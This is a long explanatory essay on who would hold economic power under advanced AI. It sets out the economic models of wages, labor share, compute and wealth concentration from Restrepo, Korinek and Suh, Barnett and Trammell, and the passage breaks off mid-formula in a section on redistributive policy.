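# Who holds economic power under advanced AI: wide diffusion of capability or human economic irrelevance

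## The two outcomes and the four questions that separate them

Economic power is the ability to command goods and to influence what an economy produces. Most adults in industrialized countries get theirs mainly from work. They sell their labor, spend what they earn, and can make demands of employers and governments because both would suffer if they stopped working. Artificial intelligence could change this in two very different ways.

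In one outcome, AI becomes a cheap tool that people without long training or much money use to do what once took an expert or a large company. This spread of AI use and its benefits across people, firms and countries is called diffusion. In the other outcome, machines do the work, their owners take the income, and most people lose their bargaining power. This outcome combines concentration and economic irrelevance. Concentration is the gathering of income, ownership or control in few hands. Economic irrelevance means that output, growth and public revenue no longer depend on human work. Concentration and irrelevance usually appear together in the debate, though either could occur without the other.

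### The two pictures as scenarios

Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve (the US central bank), described both outcomes in a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*. He presented them as scenarios and did not say which is likelier.

In the good case, competition makes AI cheap and widely available. Start-ups and small businesses use the same systems as large firms. Individuals get tutoring, programming help and advice that only the well educated or well connected used to have, and the least skilled gain most. New kinds of jobs appear. Barr cites the spreadsheet as a precedent because it took over the simpler parts of bookkeeping and made accountants more productive.

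In the bad case, employers need fewer people, and young graduates suffer along with less-educated workers. A few AI firms also come to dominate. Barr, citing the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra, attributes this to the advantages larger firms have in data, computing power and model improvements. Barr adds that firms can use AI to develop the next AI, so a leader's advantage may keep growing. Everyone else gets less access to the improving systems and falls further behind in productivity.

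This is still well short of economic irrelevance. Barr (2026), in the February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, had gone further, describing a "jobless boom" in which AI agents replace professional and service workers, robots and self-driving vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport, and a large share of the population becomes essentially unemployable. The speech also described a gradual scenario, in which real wages rise and many displaced workers retrain, and one in which AI stalls and ends up about as important as email. So it is possible that neither of the two outcomes happens.

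Wide diffusion of AI and human economic irrelevance can overlap. Suppose anyone can rent AI for pennies, and it does everything a bookkeeper does. The AI suppliers earn little because they compete, but the bookkeepers still lose their livelihood. Competition among suppliers is separate from demand for human work. Barr concedes that competition alone would not reduce inequality.

Diffusion also has losers. When a tool lets ordinary people do what experts did, more people can enter the occupation, but the experts lose part of their pay. Autor and Thompson, in *Beyond Job Displacement*, compare two US occupations between 1980 and 2018. Scanners and tracking systems took over the inventory clerks' tasks that needed training, so more people could do the job. Employment grew 175% and wages fell 13%. For accounting clerks, software took over the simpler tasks and left the harder ones. These clerks'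 wages rose 39% and their numbers fell 32%.

### Income, ownership and being needed

Economic power has three sources, and people can have one without the others. Income lets people buy things, and what they buy influences what firms make. Ownership gives a claim on future income and often a say in how a business runs. Being needed gives leverage even to people who own nothing. Train drivers on modest wages, for example, can disrupt a whole city by refusing to work.

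If wages disappeared, most people in the United States would have little capital income to fall back on. The bottom half of households hold less than 3% of wealth and the top tenth hold 59%, according to Barr.

Whether people are still needed is harder to measure. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) imagines half of all people stopping work. Today the economy would collapse, but in an economy where AI does all the essential work, "we would not be missed." The policy paper *Embodied AI* (2025) argues that employers with capable robots would rely less on workers and so respond less to what workers want.

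Autor and Thompson extend the point to politics. They argue that legislators treat workers as contributors with a right to make claims, while US law often treats working-age adults without jobs with suspicion. They fear that a democracy in which most citizens look like claimants might not last. Their argument is about perception, and retired people are a partial counterexample, since they vote in large numbers and governments keep paying them. But retired people can point to past work, and today's workers finance much of what they receive, neither of which would be true for a generation whose work had never been needed.

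The same essay shows why income and ownership should be treated separately. A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, depends on continuing political support. Autor and Thompson prefer universal basic capital, which would give each person a stake in productive assets from birth. They add that the stakes must be large enough to provide real income and influence, and that holders must not be able to sell them quickly to the rich. The shares must also carry governance rights, without which people would receive dividends while others controlled the assets.

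### Who uses, who earns, who owns, who decides

Much of the disagreement about AI and economic power comes from people answering four different questions: who can use AI, who earns from it, who owns it, and who decides what the economy produces.

The closest precedent for this division is *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023), which observed that AI companies used "democratisation" for four separate goals: wider use, wider participation in development, wider sharing of profits, and wider influence over decisions about AI. These goals can conflict. If the public wants access to a dangerous system restricted, following its wishes spreads influence but narrows use. Benefits can also spread without wider use. Even if only a few pharmaceutical researchers could use an AI drug-discovery tool, anyone who is ill could still take the resulting medicines.

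Ownership replaces participation in development here because it matters more for economic power. It is also separate from earning, since many people might earn from AI without owning any of it. For example, under the Windfall Clause, a proposal that Seger and colleagues describe, AI firms would bind themselves to give away part of any profits above a huge threshold, such as 1% of world output.

People use AI to different degrees. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) distinguishes whether people have AI agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many they can run. Someone with one basic assistant and a firm with ten thousand advanced ones both count as users. So far, even the share of people who use AI at all differs by education. In the Federal Reserve survey that Barr cites, 43% of workers with a graduate degree had used AI in the previous month, compared with 10% of those with a high school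 education or less.

People can also own capital without deciding how it is used. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (2025) distinguishes the growth of large pools of capital from the concentration of decisions about them. Millions of savers may own a fund that one executive directs, or that an AI agent directs on the executive's behalf.

The answers can diverge widely, as a hypothetical country shows. It has one million self-employed workers, who all use an AI assistant that adds $50,000 a year to what each of them produces. Three firms supply the assistant. It costs them $5,000 per user to build and run, and they charge $40,000.

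Everyone uses the assistant. Each worker keeps $10,000 of the gain, and the firms make $35,000 in profit per worker. That profit is rent, income above what it takes to keep a resource in use. Suppose a national pension fund owns 60% of the firms' shares and pays its dividends equally to all workers. If the firms pay out all their profit, each worker receives another $21,000, for a total of $31,000. But the fund's shares carry no votes. Three founders hold all the votes, and they decide what the assistant will do, whom it will serve and what it will cost next year. In this case, everyone uses the assistant, most of the gain goes to ordinary people, and ownership is fairly broad, but three people have control.

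Small changes can alter some of the answers without altering the others. If price competition pushed the fee down to $5,000, each worker would be left with $45,000 and the pension fund would get nothing. If the assistant improved enough to do the job alone, the firms could sell to customers directly. The workers would then live on the fund's dividends, and threatening to stop working would give them no bargaining power.

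### The economic terms, with numbers

**Labor share** is the part of an economy's income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to the owners of machines, buildings, software and firms. If an economy produces $100 and workers receive $60, the labor share is 60%, roughly the figure Autor and Thompson give for industrialized countries. The share for US nonfarm business was 52.7% in the third quarter of 2026, by the measure in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Pay can rise while the labor share falls. If output triples to $300 and pay rises to $90, workers earn 50% more, but their share halves to 30%.

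**Elasticity of substitution** measures how readily producers replace one input with another when relative prices change. If wages rise 10% relative to the cost of machines and firms respond by using 5% more machines per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. Inputs with an elasticity below one are **gross complements**, and those with an elasticity above one are **gross substitutes**.

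The dividing line at one matters because of what happens when capital piles up. With a constant elasticity σ, and with each input earning what an extra unit of it adds to output, the ratio of capital income to labor income moves in proportion to

(capital ÷ labor)^((σ − 1)/σ).

If the capital share starts at 40% and capital per worker doubles, the effect on workers' share depends on σ. With σ = 0.5, the return on a unit of capital falls to a quarter of its old level relative to wages, and the capital share drops to 25%, so workers' share rises from 60% to 75%. With σ = 2, the relative return falls only to about 71% of its old level, and the capital share rises to about 49%, so workers' share falls to about 51%.

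In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell uses hammers to explain complements. A third hammer adds little when a person has only two hands, but more hammers make hands more valuable. Trammell argues that labor and capital have historically been complements, with the capital share in developed countries staying between 20% and 40%, and that robots and AI that could work without people would make them substitutes. A good deal of evidence supports the historical claim, including a review of 77 studies that found low substitutability in the US to be a robust result. The claim about robots and AI is a prediction about technology. As firms use it now, AI seems to complement at least some workers. *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland paper from August 2026, estimates that AI complements the combination of high-skill labor and equipment, and that AI's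 weight in production is still small.

**Compute** is the computing capacity on which AI runs. One measure is flops, or basic arithmetic operations per second. Restrepo puts the economy's capacity at about 10²¹ flops, citing a 2023 estimate, and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. The economy's compute would then equal between 1,000 and 100,000 brains, far fewer than the billions of people in the world. The brain figures are very uncertain, and the capacity figure is already old.

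**AGI**, artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do all economically valuable work given enough compute. Restrepo stresses that this makes automation feasible, but not necessarily worthwhile. Suppose an AI system can review a contract as well as a lawyer who charges $200, but uses $500 of compute. The client hires the lawyer. If the compute cost falls to $20, the lawyer can still get the work by lowering the fee to $20.

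The **Gini coefficient** measures inequality from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. For income, it is the average gap between all pairs of people (counting each person paired with themselves) divided by twice the average income. Four people with incomes of $10, $20, $30 and $40 have a Gini of 0.25. If one of them has all $100, it is 0.75, the maximum for a group of four. That maximum approaches 1 as the group grows. Trammell gives US figures of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The gap between the income figure and the other two is one reason the labor share matters so much. Wages are spread far more evenly than assets, so an economy that paid out less in wages and more in dividends would, without redistribution, tend toward the inequality of its asset ownership.

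### What each kind of evidence can answer

Economic models show what follows from their assumptions. Restrepo derives that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero from two main premises, that AI can do every kind of work with a finite amount of compute and that compute grows without limit. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of these premises or a background assumption, such as competitive markets. The derivation cannot show whether the premises are true. Arguments about competition between firms have the same limit, and they usually leave more of their reasoning unstated.

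Experiments are much better at establishing cause, but they cover single tasks. In one that Barr describes, professionals with AI finished writing assignments in 40% less time, and the quality of their work rose 18%. That is evidence about what users can do, but not about who earns from it. According to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), higher output per worker may lead to higher wages, lower prices, shorter hours, more profit or fewer jobs, depending on competition, ownership, taxes and bargaining.

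Labor and industry data cover whole economies, but only up to the present. In February Barr judged that research so far fitted the gradual scenario best, without ruling out the extreme ones. But the early stages of both outcomes could look alike. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of humans and machines beat either alone at chess for a while, until the machines improved and the human stopped adding anything. A study of chess in that period would have found strong evidence that people and computers were complements.

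Historical data cover longer periods and suggest that workers may benefit late. Autor and Thompson recount that factories wiped out whole artisan trades during the Industrial Revolution, and that working-class living standards took five decades to begin rising. The eventual rise supports the optimists, but factories still needed workers, and people disagree about whether AI will.

Surveys record what people do and what they believe. In the Federal Reserve's survey, workers who used AI were more likely to say it would improve their careers than replace their jobs, but these expectations are weak evidence of what will happen to their careers. Expert opinion also has limits. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults will still work for a living in 2030, in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less certain about 2040 and 2050.

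## Models of wages when machines can do all work

Restrepo shows in a few steps that labor's share of income shrinks toward zero once AI can do every kind of work. The same steps show that wages do not go to zero. On Restrepo's assumptions, average wages end up higher than in an economy without AI. Most objections to the result target one particular step in the derivation.

### Why output becomes a sum

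Restrepo treats the economy as a long list of kinds of work, each of which people or computers can do. If a computer needs α units of compute to match one hour of a person's work, the economy gets this much of that work done:

(hours of human labor) + (compute used ÷ α)

Today α is infinite for some kinds of work, because no amount of compute can do them. AGI makes every α finite, even for physical work, since computers can operate other machines and Restrepo counts the energy as part of the compute. Total compute, Q, is limited at any moment but grows without bound.

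Some of this work is bottleneck work, meaning the economy cannot keep growing without more of it. If its quantity stayed fixed while everything else expanded, its price would rise without limit. Restrepo's examples include producing food and energy, moving goods, science and policing. The rest is supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics. People may value it highly, but the economy can keep growing without more of it.

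Bottleneck work has to expand as the economy grows, but the number of workers does not grow with it, so machines eventually do some of every kind of bottleneck work. From then on, an hour of human work that would take a machine 10 units of compute frees those 10 units for use elsewhere, which makes the person equivalent to 10 extra units of compute. Restrepo calls this number the person's compute-equivalent units, or CEU. It depends on which work the person can do that would take a machine the most compute. Someone who can file papers (1 unit an hour) and calm angry customers (10 units an hour) has a CEU of 10.

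Human work and compute therefore go into a single pool. Restrepo assumes constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the inputs doubles output, so output is proportional to the size of the pool:

Y = A(Q + Σ CEU × H) + N

H is the number of people with each skill, Σ sums over the skills, and A is the output from one more unit of compute. N covers people doing supplementary work that machines do not yet do. N has an upper limit because machines would take over any of this work worth more than the compute needed to do it.

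Before AGI, people and computers can multiply each other's value, as when a better computer makes a programmer more productive. After AGI, their contributions are added instead, so extra compute raises output without changing what each worker contributes. In a competitive market, each worker earns that contribution, A × CEU, which is the cost of the compute that would replace them. People in supplementary work that hasn't been automated earn less. It hasn't been automated because so many people do it so cheaply that the compute is worth more elsewhere.

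Suppose machines do some of every kind of work, all human work combined equals 100 units of compute, and each unit produces $1.

| Machine compute (units) | Output | Labor income | Labor share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $200 | $100 | 50% |
| 900 | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| 9,900 | $10,000 | $100 | 1% |

Workers go from half of the economy's income to a hundredth of it without becoming any poorer.

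The claim that workers gain on average rests on a thought experiment. If a group of workers could produce more by moving to a zone without AI and working as people did before, they would already have moved there in a competitive economy, which by assumption gets the most out of its resources. So total wages with AGI cannot be lower than total wages without it.

However, this comparison is with an economy that has no compute at all, whereas today's wages already include what workers gain from using computers. In *Discussion*, a formal response to Restrepo's chapter, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that going from today's partial automation to full automation would help workers. The model also assumes that workers receive what they contribute. Thompson et al. add that this might not hold if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

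### How much compute it would take

Restrepo puts the human brain at 10¹⁶ operations a second and all computers at 10²¹. Eight billion people would then perform 8 × 10²⁵ operations a second, 80,000 times as many as all computers. If compute doubled every year, machines would match people after about 16 years, or about 23 years if each brain performs 10¹⁸ operations a second. Labor's share could then be at most 50%, and seven more doublings would bring it below 1%.

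The 10²¹ figure is now too low. It comes from AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), which roughly estimated 3.98 × 10²¹ operations a second for the main types of AI chip, probably at their maximum speed. As of January 2026, the research group Epoch AI had counted the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At about 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip, the total is about 1.5 × 10²². Growth has also been faster than a doubling a year, at roughly 3.3 times a year since 2022 by Epoch AI's estimate. At that pace from January 2026, AI chips would match eight billion brains in about 7 years on the low brain figure and 11 on the high one.

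These dates are for raw computing capacity and would mean little without AGI. Even with AGI, an AI system might need far more or far less compute than a brain does for the same job. A thousandfold error in either direction shifts the dates by about six years.

The growth might not last either. Thompson and colleagues point out that microprocessor performance improved by 52% a year between 1994 and 2003 but only 4% a year between 2015 and 2018. Graphics chips kept improving for longer, but they face the same physical limits. Once chips stop improving, doubling the compute roughly doubles the cost. Thompson and colleagues also cite a 2024 computer vision study, which estimated that hiring people for tasks machines could already do would remain cost-effective for decades, even if automation costs fell by 50% a year.

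In Restrepo's model, the transition is easier on workers if a shortage of compute limits automation, because firms then automate gradually and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful and only the algorithms are missing, each breakthrough spreads at once. When a breakthrough automates the last of a worker's tasks, that worker takes a sudden pay cut, while workers whose tasks have not yet been automated may earn large temporary premiums.

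### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a high wage

A common reply to fears of this kind is that people will always have a comparative advantage in something, which is true by definition. A person's comparative advantage is the work for which they give up the least value elsewhere, so even someone worse than a machine at everything has one. *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Smith, 2024) builds an optimistic case on this. In one example, an AI doctor creates $1,000 of value in an hour from a gigaflop of compute, and a human doctor creates $200. The same gigaflop would create $2,000 in electrical engineering, so using it for medicine loses $1,000, and the human keeps the job.

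The doctor's wage depends on engineering remaining that valuable. As compute expands, AI takes on less and less valuable engineering projects. When the next project is worth less than $1,000, AI starts to see patients as well. The human doctor does a fifth as much in an hour as the gigaflop, and from then on earns a fifth of its price. The doctor has a job whether a gigaflop is worth $1,000 or $100, but earns $200 in the first case and $20 in the second.

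Restrepo uses the same argument to answer the objection that people and AI should specialize, like two trading countries. In David Ricardo's original example of trade, at least one of the two countries specializes. When one is much larger, as the stock of compute is in this comparison, it makes both goods, and its costs set their relative prices.

Smith expects the price of compute to hold up, because a society that AI has made rich will want ever more AI. In the basic version of Restrepo's model, the value of compute instead falls toward A and stays there when compute is the constraint. But in another version, AI does scientific research, so technology keeps improving and every unit of compute and labor produces more. If compute grows 10% a year and new ideas become harder to find at a moderate rate (β = 2 in the model), technology grows 5% a year and output 15%. By the wage formula, pay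 would also grow 5% a year, as Smith expects, while labor's share of income would still vanish, as Restrepo predicts.

Smith's comparative advantage argument, which he did not present as a guarantee, depends on a limit on AI that does not also limit people. Compute is such a limit, since people do not run on chips, but energy is not, since people need it too. Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they used city land and human effort. Motor vehicles made it more profitable to use that land and effort elsewhere, and the number of horses collapsed. When Smith reposted the essay in 2026, he wrote in a new introduction that the danger is AI taking the land and energy, and he favored some legal limit on data centers' use of them.

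### Scarce land and scarce tools

Matthew Barnett developed the same danger into a forecast in January 2025, in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. Barnett puts the chance that human wages fall below what it costs to stay alive at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The argument uses a standard production function:

output = technology × laborᵃ × capitalᵇ × landᶜ, with a + b + c = 1

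AGI adds to the supply of labor. If labor and capital both grow by a factor of g while land stays fixed, wages change by a factor of g⁻ᶜ, where c is land's share of income. A thousandfold increase in labor and capital cuts wages by half if c = 0.1 and by 87% if c = 0.3. Better technology raises wages, and doubling productivity would offset the entire fall when c = 0.1.

Barnett expects technological progress to hold wages up for a while but not indefinitely, because technology cannot improve forever. Growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. In the preindustrial world, starvation put a floor under wages because it reduced the number of workers, which raised pay. With AGI, the floor is the cost of running a machine, which could be much lower than the cost of feeding a person.

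Physical limits on technology are a good reason to expect wages to decline eventually, but they give little evidence about the next 20 years. The one-in-three figure depends more on Barnett's other worry, that AI workers will multiply faster than the railroads, factories and other equipment they need. Barnett thinks faster innovation could plausibly outweigh this for many years. Low wages would not have to mean poverty. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect wages to collapse while most people become much better off through other income, which depends on who owns the machines.

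Trammell, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that we cannot tell from economic theory alone whether wages will rise or fall. If machines can replace people perfectly and resources are scarce, wages fall. If machines and people still complement each other a little and nothing else is scarce, wages rise, at least when capital is all of one kind. If machines can replace people perfectly and nothing is scarce, the effect on wages depends on how much capital it takes to build a robot.

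In one of Trammell's models, wages fall if robots are cheap enough, even with unlimited land. Suppose that capital earns a third of income and each worker initially uses $150,000 of equipment. The most profitable split of capital gives each worker, human or robot, equipment worth half of what a robot costs. If a robot that replaces a person costs $300,000, people still work with $150,000 of equipment, and wages end up where they started. If it costs $2.4 million, they work with $1.2 million of equipment, and wages double. If it costs $37,500, they work with only $18,750 of equipment, and wages halve.

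In Trammell's most pessimistic example, capital can work by itself or alongside people, but it becomes more productive only when working by itself. Owners shift their capital to that use because it earns more, workers are left with fewer and fewer tools, and wages fall toward zero. This weakens the thought experiment about a zone without AI, because workers there would need land and equipment and would have to outbid AI firms for both. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails when other resources are scarce, but expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too. Trammell also thinks natural resources matter little for now, since they earn only a small share of income.

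### Whether human work has a hardest task

Restrepo assumes that AI will be able to do all work. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) compare that case with one in which it never can. They break jobs into small mental steps and rank the steps by how much compute a machine needs to do them. Machines take over the steps in that order, starting with those that need the least compute. If human brains can only do tasks up to some level of complexity, machines reach that level at a definite date and automation is complete. Some work always remains for people if there is no such limit.

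New occupations do not show that task complexity is unlimited. Prompt engineering, the job of writing good instructions for AI, was new, but Korinek and Suh point out that it recombines old steps such as reading a result, evaluating it and deciding whether to try again.

Wages in the model first rise with automation and then fall. They rise because machines take over some steps cheaply and workers concentrate on the rest, which become more valuable. They fall once too many workers crowd into too few steps. In one illustration, the economy has ten times as much capital as labor, and the steps complement each other strongly. Wages start at 1 with no automation, climb to nearly 7 when machines can do about 83% of the work, and return to 1 at 91%, by which point output has grown elevenfold.

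Full automation leaves wages no lower than they were with no automation, but far below their peak. This helps reconcile the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's model with the gain for workers in Restrepo's. Nobody knows how close today's wages are to the peak.

If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. With Korinek and Suh's parameter values, if machines take over 1% of the remaining work each year, wages grow 2% a year, much as they have in rich countries. Faster automation raises wage growth until it peaks at 18% a year, when machines take over 9% of the remaining work annually. At an automation rate of 12%, wages grow only 12% a year while output grows 18%, so the labor share shrinks toward zero even though pay keeps rising. Above an automation rate of 18%, wages collapse, even though some work always remains that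 only people can do.

If task complexity has a limit, wages collapse however much people save. In a simulation with full automation after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before then. With full automation after five years, they collapse after about three. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation followed by a long stretch of harder tasks. Wages crash, then start to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up. But if the economy also needs a mineral in fixed supply, workers eventually lose their advantage even with unlimited task complexity. If the mineral's share of income is 10%, wages peak after about 10 years.

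The final wage level in these simulations deserves little weight. Trammell, who discussed the calculation with Korinek, considers it arbitrary because there are many equally reasonable ways to model today's economy with the one change that machines can replace people, and each gives a different wage. The speed of automation is also an assumption. In *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, Nottingham adopts Trammell's point that high wages give firms a reason to automate. If so, the favorable case of slow automation and fast-growing pay may not last, because the rising pay would speed up automation.

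The newer *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models only the years to 2030 and assumes that people still do physical work. In its most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and the labor share falls from 60% to 45%. Wages in cognitive occupations end up 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI, and wages in all other occupations end up 34% higher. Electricians and builders gain because the economy still needs them and their numbers cannot grow quickly. The model leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which could take that advantage away.

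### Whether the share goes all the way to zero

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, criticizes Trammell's *Capital in the 22nd Century*, written with Dwarkesh Patel, for conflating a rising capital share with one that reaches 100%. Albrecht sketches three scenarios. If machines remain hard to substitute for workers, the capital share stays at about 30% to 40%, as in the past. If substitution becomes easy but investment eventually stops being profitable, the capital share climbs to perhaps 50% to 70% and levels off. Labor's share goes to zero only if investment stays profitable forever, however much capital there already is.

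The middle scenario could last a long time. If the elasticity of substitution is 2 and the capital share starts at 40%, ten times as much capital per worker raises the share to 68%, and a hundred times as much raises it to 87%.

Investment stays worthwhile only if its return covers both depreciation and the 3% to 5% a year that savers want for waiting to spend their money. Albrecht thinks AI makes this harder because chips lose value quickly as better ones appear. Depreciation might be 30% a year and the required return 33%.

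Obsolescence is a weaker obstacle than that figure suggests. Old chips lose value because new computing capacity is cheaper, but the lower price also raises the return on new chips. If a unit of compute costs $100 and earns $33 a year, it just meets the 33% requirement. If the price drops to $70 and the unit still earns $33, the return is 47%. Accumulation would instead stop if compute earned less, because land or energy ran short or because people had enough of what it produces. Restrepo assumes that compute grows without limit, and Thompson and colleagues want future models to explain who would keep paying for it.

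In Restrepo's model, people and compute are perfect substitutes in the work both do, yet a worker still earns the cost of the compute that would do the job. Labor's share falls toward zero only because compute keeps growing. Albrecht therefore goes too far in describing another way for the share to reach zero, in which capital and labor become perfect substitutes and labor is worthless.

### Work that people want from other people

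All of this assumes that buyers do not care who does the work. Thompson and colleagues give sport as a counterexample, because spectators pay to watch human struggle and achievement, which compute cannot supply. In the interview *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell discuss a broader "relational sector" that might stay scarce.

Restrepo replies that enough compute can make up for a missing human touch, and gives the example of an AI therapist that matches the best in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never tires and is available at any hour. Restrepo doubts that many people would insist on a human therapist, or keep a sick child away from a superhuman medical team because it was not human. If people did have some preference for humans, the model could represent it by requiring more compute for the same work. This argument is convincing for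 medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but weak for sport, where spectators want to see human effort.

A few exceptions like sport would not keep the labor share from vanishing unless spending on human work grew as fast as the economy. If people always spent 20% of their income on services that only humans can provide, human workers would receive at least $2,000 in an economy with an income of $10,000, compared with $100 in the last row of the table above. Such services would be bottleneck work that compute cannot do, so Restrepo's first premise would be false. If people instead bought a fixed amount of human service at a stable price and spent everything else on machine-made goods, the labor share would still go to zero.

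Some evidence supports the more hopeful case. Thompson and colleagues cite evidence that people shift their spending toward health care, education and entertainment as they get richer, though nothing guarantees that humans will keep providing these. Auctions also show that people pay for work to be made by humans. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (McGurk and Khachaturov, 2026) describes experiments by Mandel and Imas in which bidders valued artwork less if they believed AI had played a part in it, and even a minimal part lowered its value disproportionately.

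The auctions measure a premium on single items, which doesn't imply a growing share of spending. If a handmade bowl always sells for twice the price of a machine-made one, and the machine-made one falls from $20 to $1, the handmade one falls from $40 to $2. McGurk and Khachaturov expect some human work to command high prices but doubt that it can support many people. Industrialization did not generally make skilled artisans rich; factories undercut them and eventually displaced much of their trade. McGurk and Khachaturov think AI may be different because it floods the market with cheap imitations of creative work, which makes proof of human origin more valuable. They also warn that any premium might not go to care workers, many of whom are low-paid women and migrants.

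Governments could also reserve work for people by law. Korinek and Suh call jobs "nostalgic" if society keeps them human after machines can do them, as it might with priests, judges and lawmakers. They show that enough such jobs would keep wages growing, but doubt that all of them would stay reserved. For example, it would be hard to justify keeping human judges if AI judges proved clearly fairer. Holding back automation across the whole economy would also raise wages, but it would reduce output. In their simulation of a policy that maximizes wage growth, the loss is small at first and eventually approaches 100% of what the economy could have produced.

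## Models of who owns the machines

In most models of full automation, labor's share of income falls toward zero, so people would live on what they own or what others give them. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel conclude that without strong redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to whoever was richest when machines took over the work, or to their heirs.

### Why accumulation used to correct itself

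The argument starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that wealth gathers in fewer and fewer hands until a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts the process. The rich save more of their income than the poor. They also earn higher returns, because they can pay for better managers and enter deals that small savers cannot. Piketty found, for example, that the larger a US university's endowment was in 1980, the better its investments did over the next 30 years.

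Trammell and Patel accept this but think Piketty was wrong about where it led in the past. Suppose a few families own all the oases in a desert and sell the water. A family that digs another well earns more. But if every family keeps digging, water becomes so plentiful and its price falls so far that the families earn less in total, while everyone who buys water benefits. Capital has worked like this because machines needed people to use them, so building more machines raised wages.

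Besides the review of 77 studies, Trammell and Patel point out that among technologically advanced countries, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly looked for ways to save labor, which suggests that labor was the scarce input. And the leading economies have grown at a roughly steady rate for centuries, whereas better technology should have made growth accelerate if machines could already expand output without more workers.

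Piketty's main counterexample was Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century, when capital was unusually scarce but its share of income still dipped. Both countries regulated capital heavily at the time, and the economist Matthew Rognlie found that the anomaly disappears after excluding housing and correcting for depreciation and changing prices. Trammell and Patel have the stronger argument, though they acknowledge that the capital share in US nonfarm business has recently reached 44%, above its historical range.

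Robots that need no operators would end the correction, because another robot would stay useful however many there already were.

### Who would start with what

If everyone owned the same mix of assets, the US Gini coefficient for income would rise from 0.42 toward 0.75, the coefficient for wealth, as the capital share approached 100%. But people own different assets. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. In the poorer half of the population, about half of all wealth is real estate, mostly people's own homes. A cheap house contributes nothing to making chips or robots, and little of its value is in the land. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

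Company shares stand to gain more from automation, but far fewer people own them. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stock. The richest 1% of households held 54% of publicly traded stock in 2023, the next 9% held 39%, the next 40% held 6%, and the bottom half held 1%. Even if ownership were equal within each group, the Gini coefficient would be 0.90.

Ownership of private companies is more concentrated than ownership of public ones, and many AI start-ups are private. Trammell and Patel estimate that private firms' share of US corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%. One cause is that more of a firm's value now lies in unpublished technology, which large investors can examine before they buy and small ones cannot. The trend could reinforce itself, because firms list on a stock exchange to raise money from many investors, and they would have little reason to list if a few people held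 nearly all the money. AI might counteract the trend by making it cheaper to value private firms or to pool small savings.

If everyone then faced the same taxes, saved at the same rate, earned the same return and suffered no losses, income inequality would plateau at a high level. Trammell and Patel illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95. The highest Gini on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

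### How the gap would grow

Small differences in saving would increase inequality further. Suppose two owners each start with $1 million and earn 10% a year. The first reinvests half of the income, so that fortune grows 5% a year. The second reinvests 30%, for growth of 3% a year. After 100 years the first has about $132 million and the second about $19 million, a ratio of 6.8 to 1. The first owner spends less than the second for the first 17 years and more from then on. If access to private firms raised the first owner's return to 12%, the ratio would be nearly 18 to 1.

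In the past, the saver's extra machines would have lowered the return on everyone's capital and raised wages. New entrepreneurs would have made fortunes, and young people with no inheritance could have saved out of their pay. Under full automation, the entrepreneurs might be AI systems that belong to existing owners, and a person born without capital would have no wage to save from.

That leaves spending as the main limit on old fortunes, and families can restrict it with trusts that stop heirs from touching the principal. Investors can also fall behind by being too cautious or go broke by taking too much risk. This is the weakest part of the argument because it requires families to keep saving and investing for many generations, and heirs may divide the money, give it away or have other goals. Even without compounding, the initial gap would be large.

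Countries would diverge for a similar reason. For about 75 years the poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because they had many workers who became much more productive with imported equipment and know-how. If machines no longer need workers, that advantage disappears, and a country with a twentieth as much capital per person as the United States would tend to stay at about a twentieth of its income. Natural resources could help a few countries, as oil is already drawing data centers to the Gulf. But resources earn only about 5% of world income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries, including about half of South Africa's.

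### Shares of income and shares of ownership

A high capital share makes a country unequal only if people hold capital unequally. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, build their comparison of policies on this. They divide income among physical capital (which includes chips and robots), human mental work and AI software. With no taxes or foreign owners, their formula amounts to:

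income inequality = (capital's share)² × V(capital) + (labor's share)² × V(labor) + (software's share)² × V(software) + overlap

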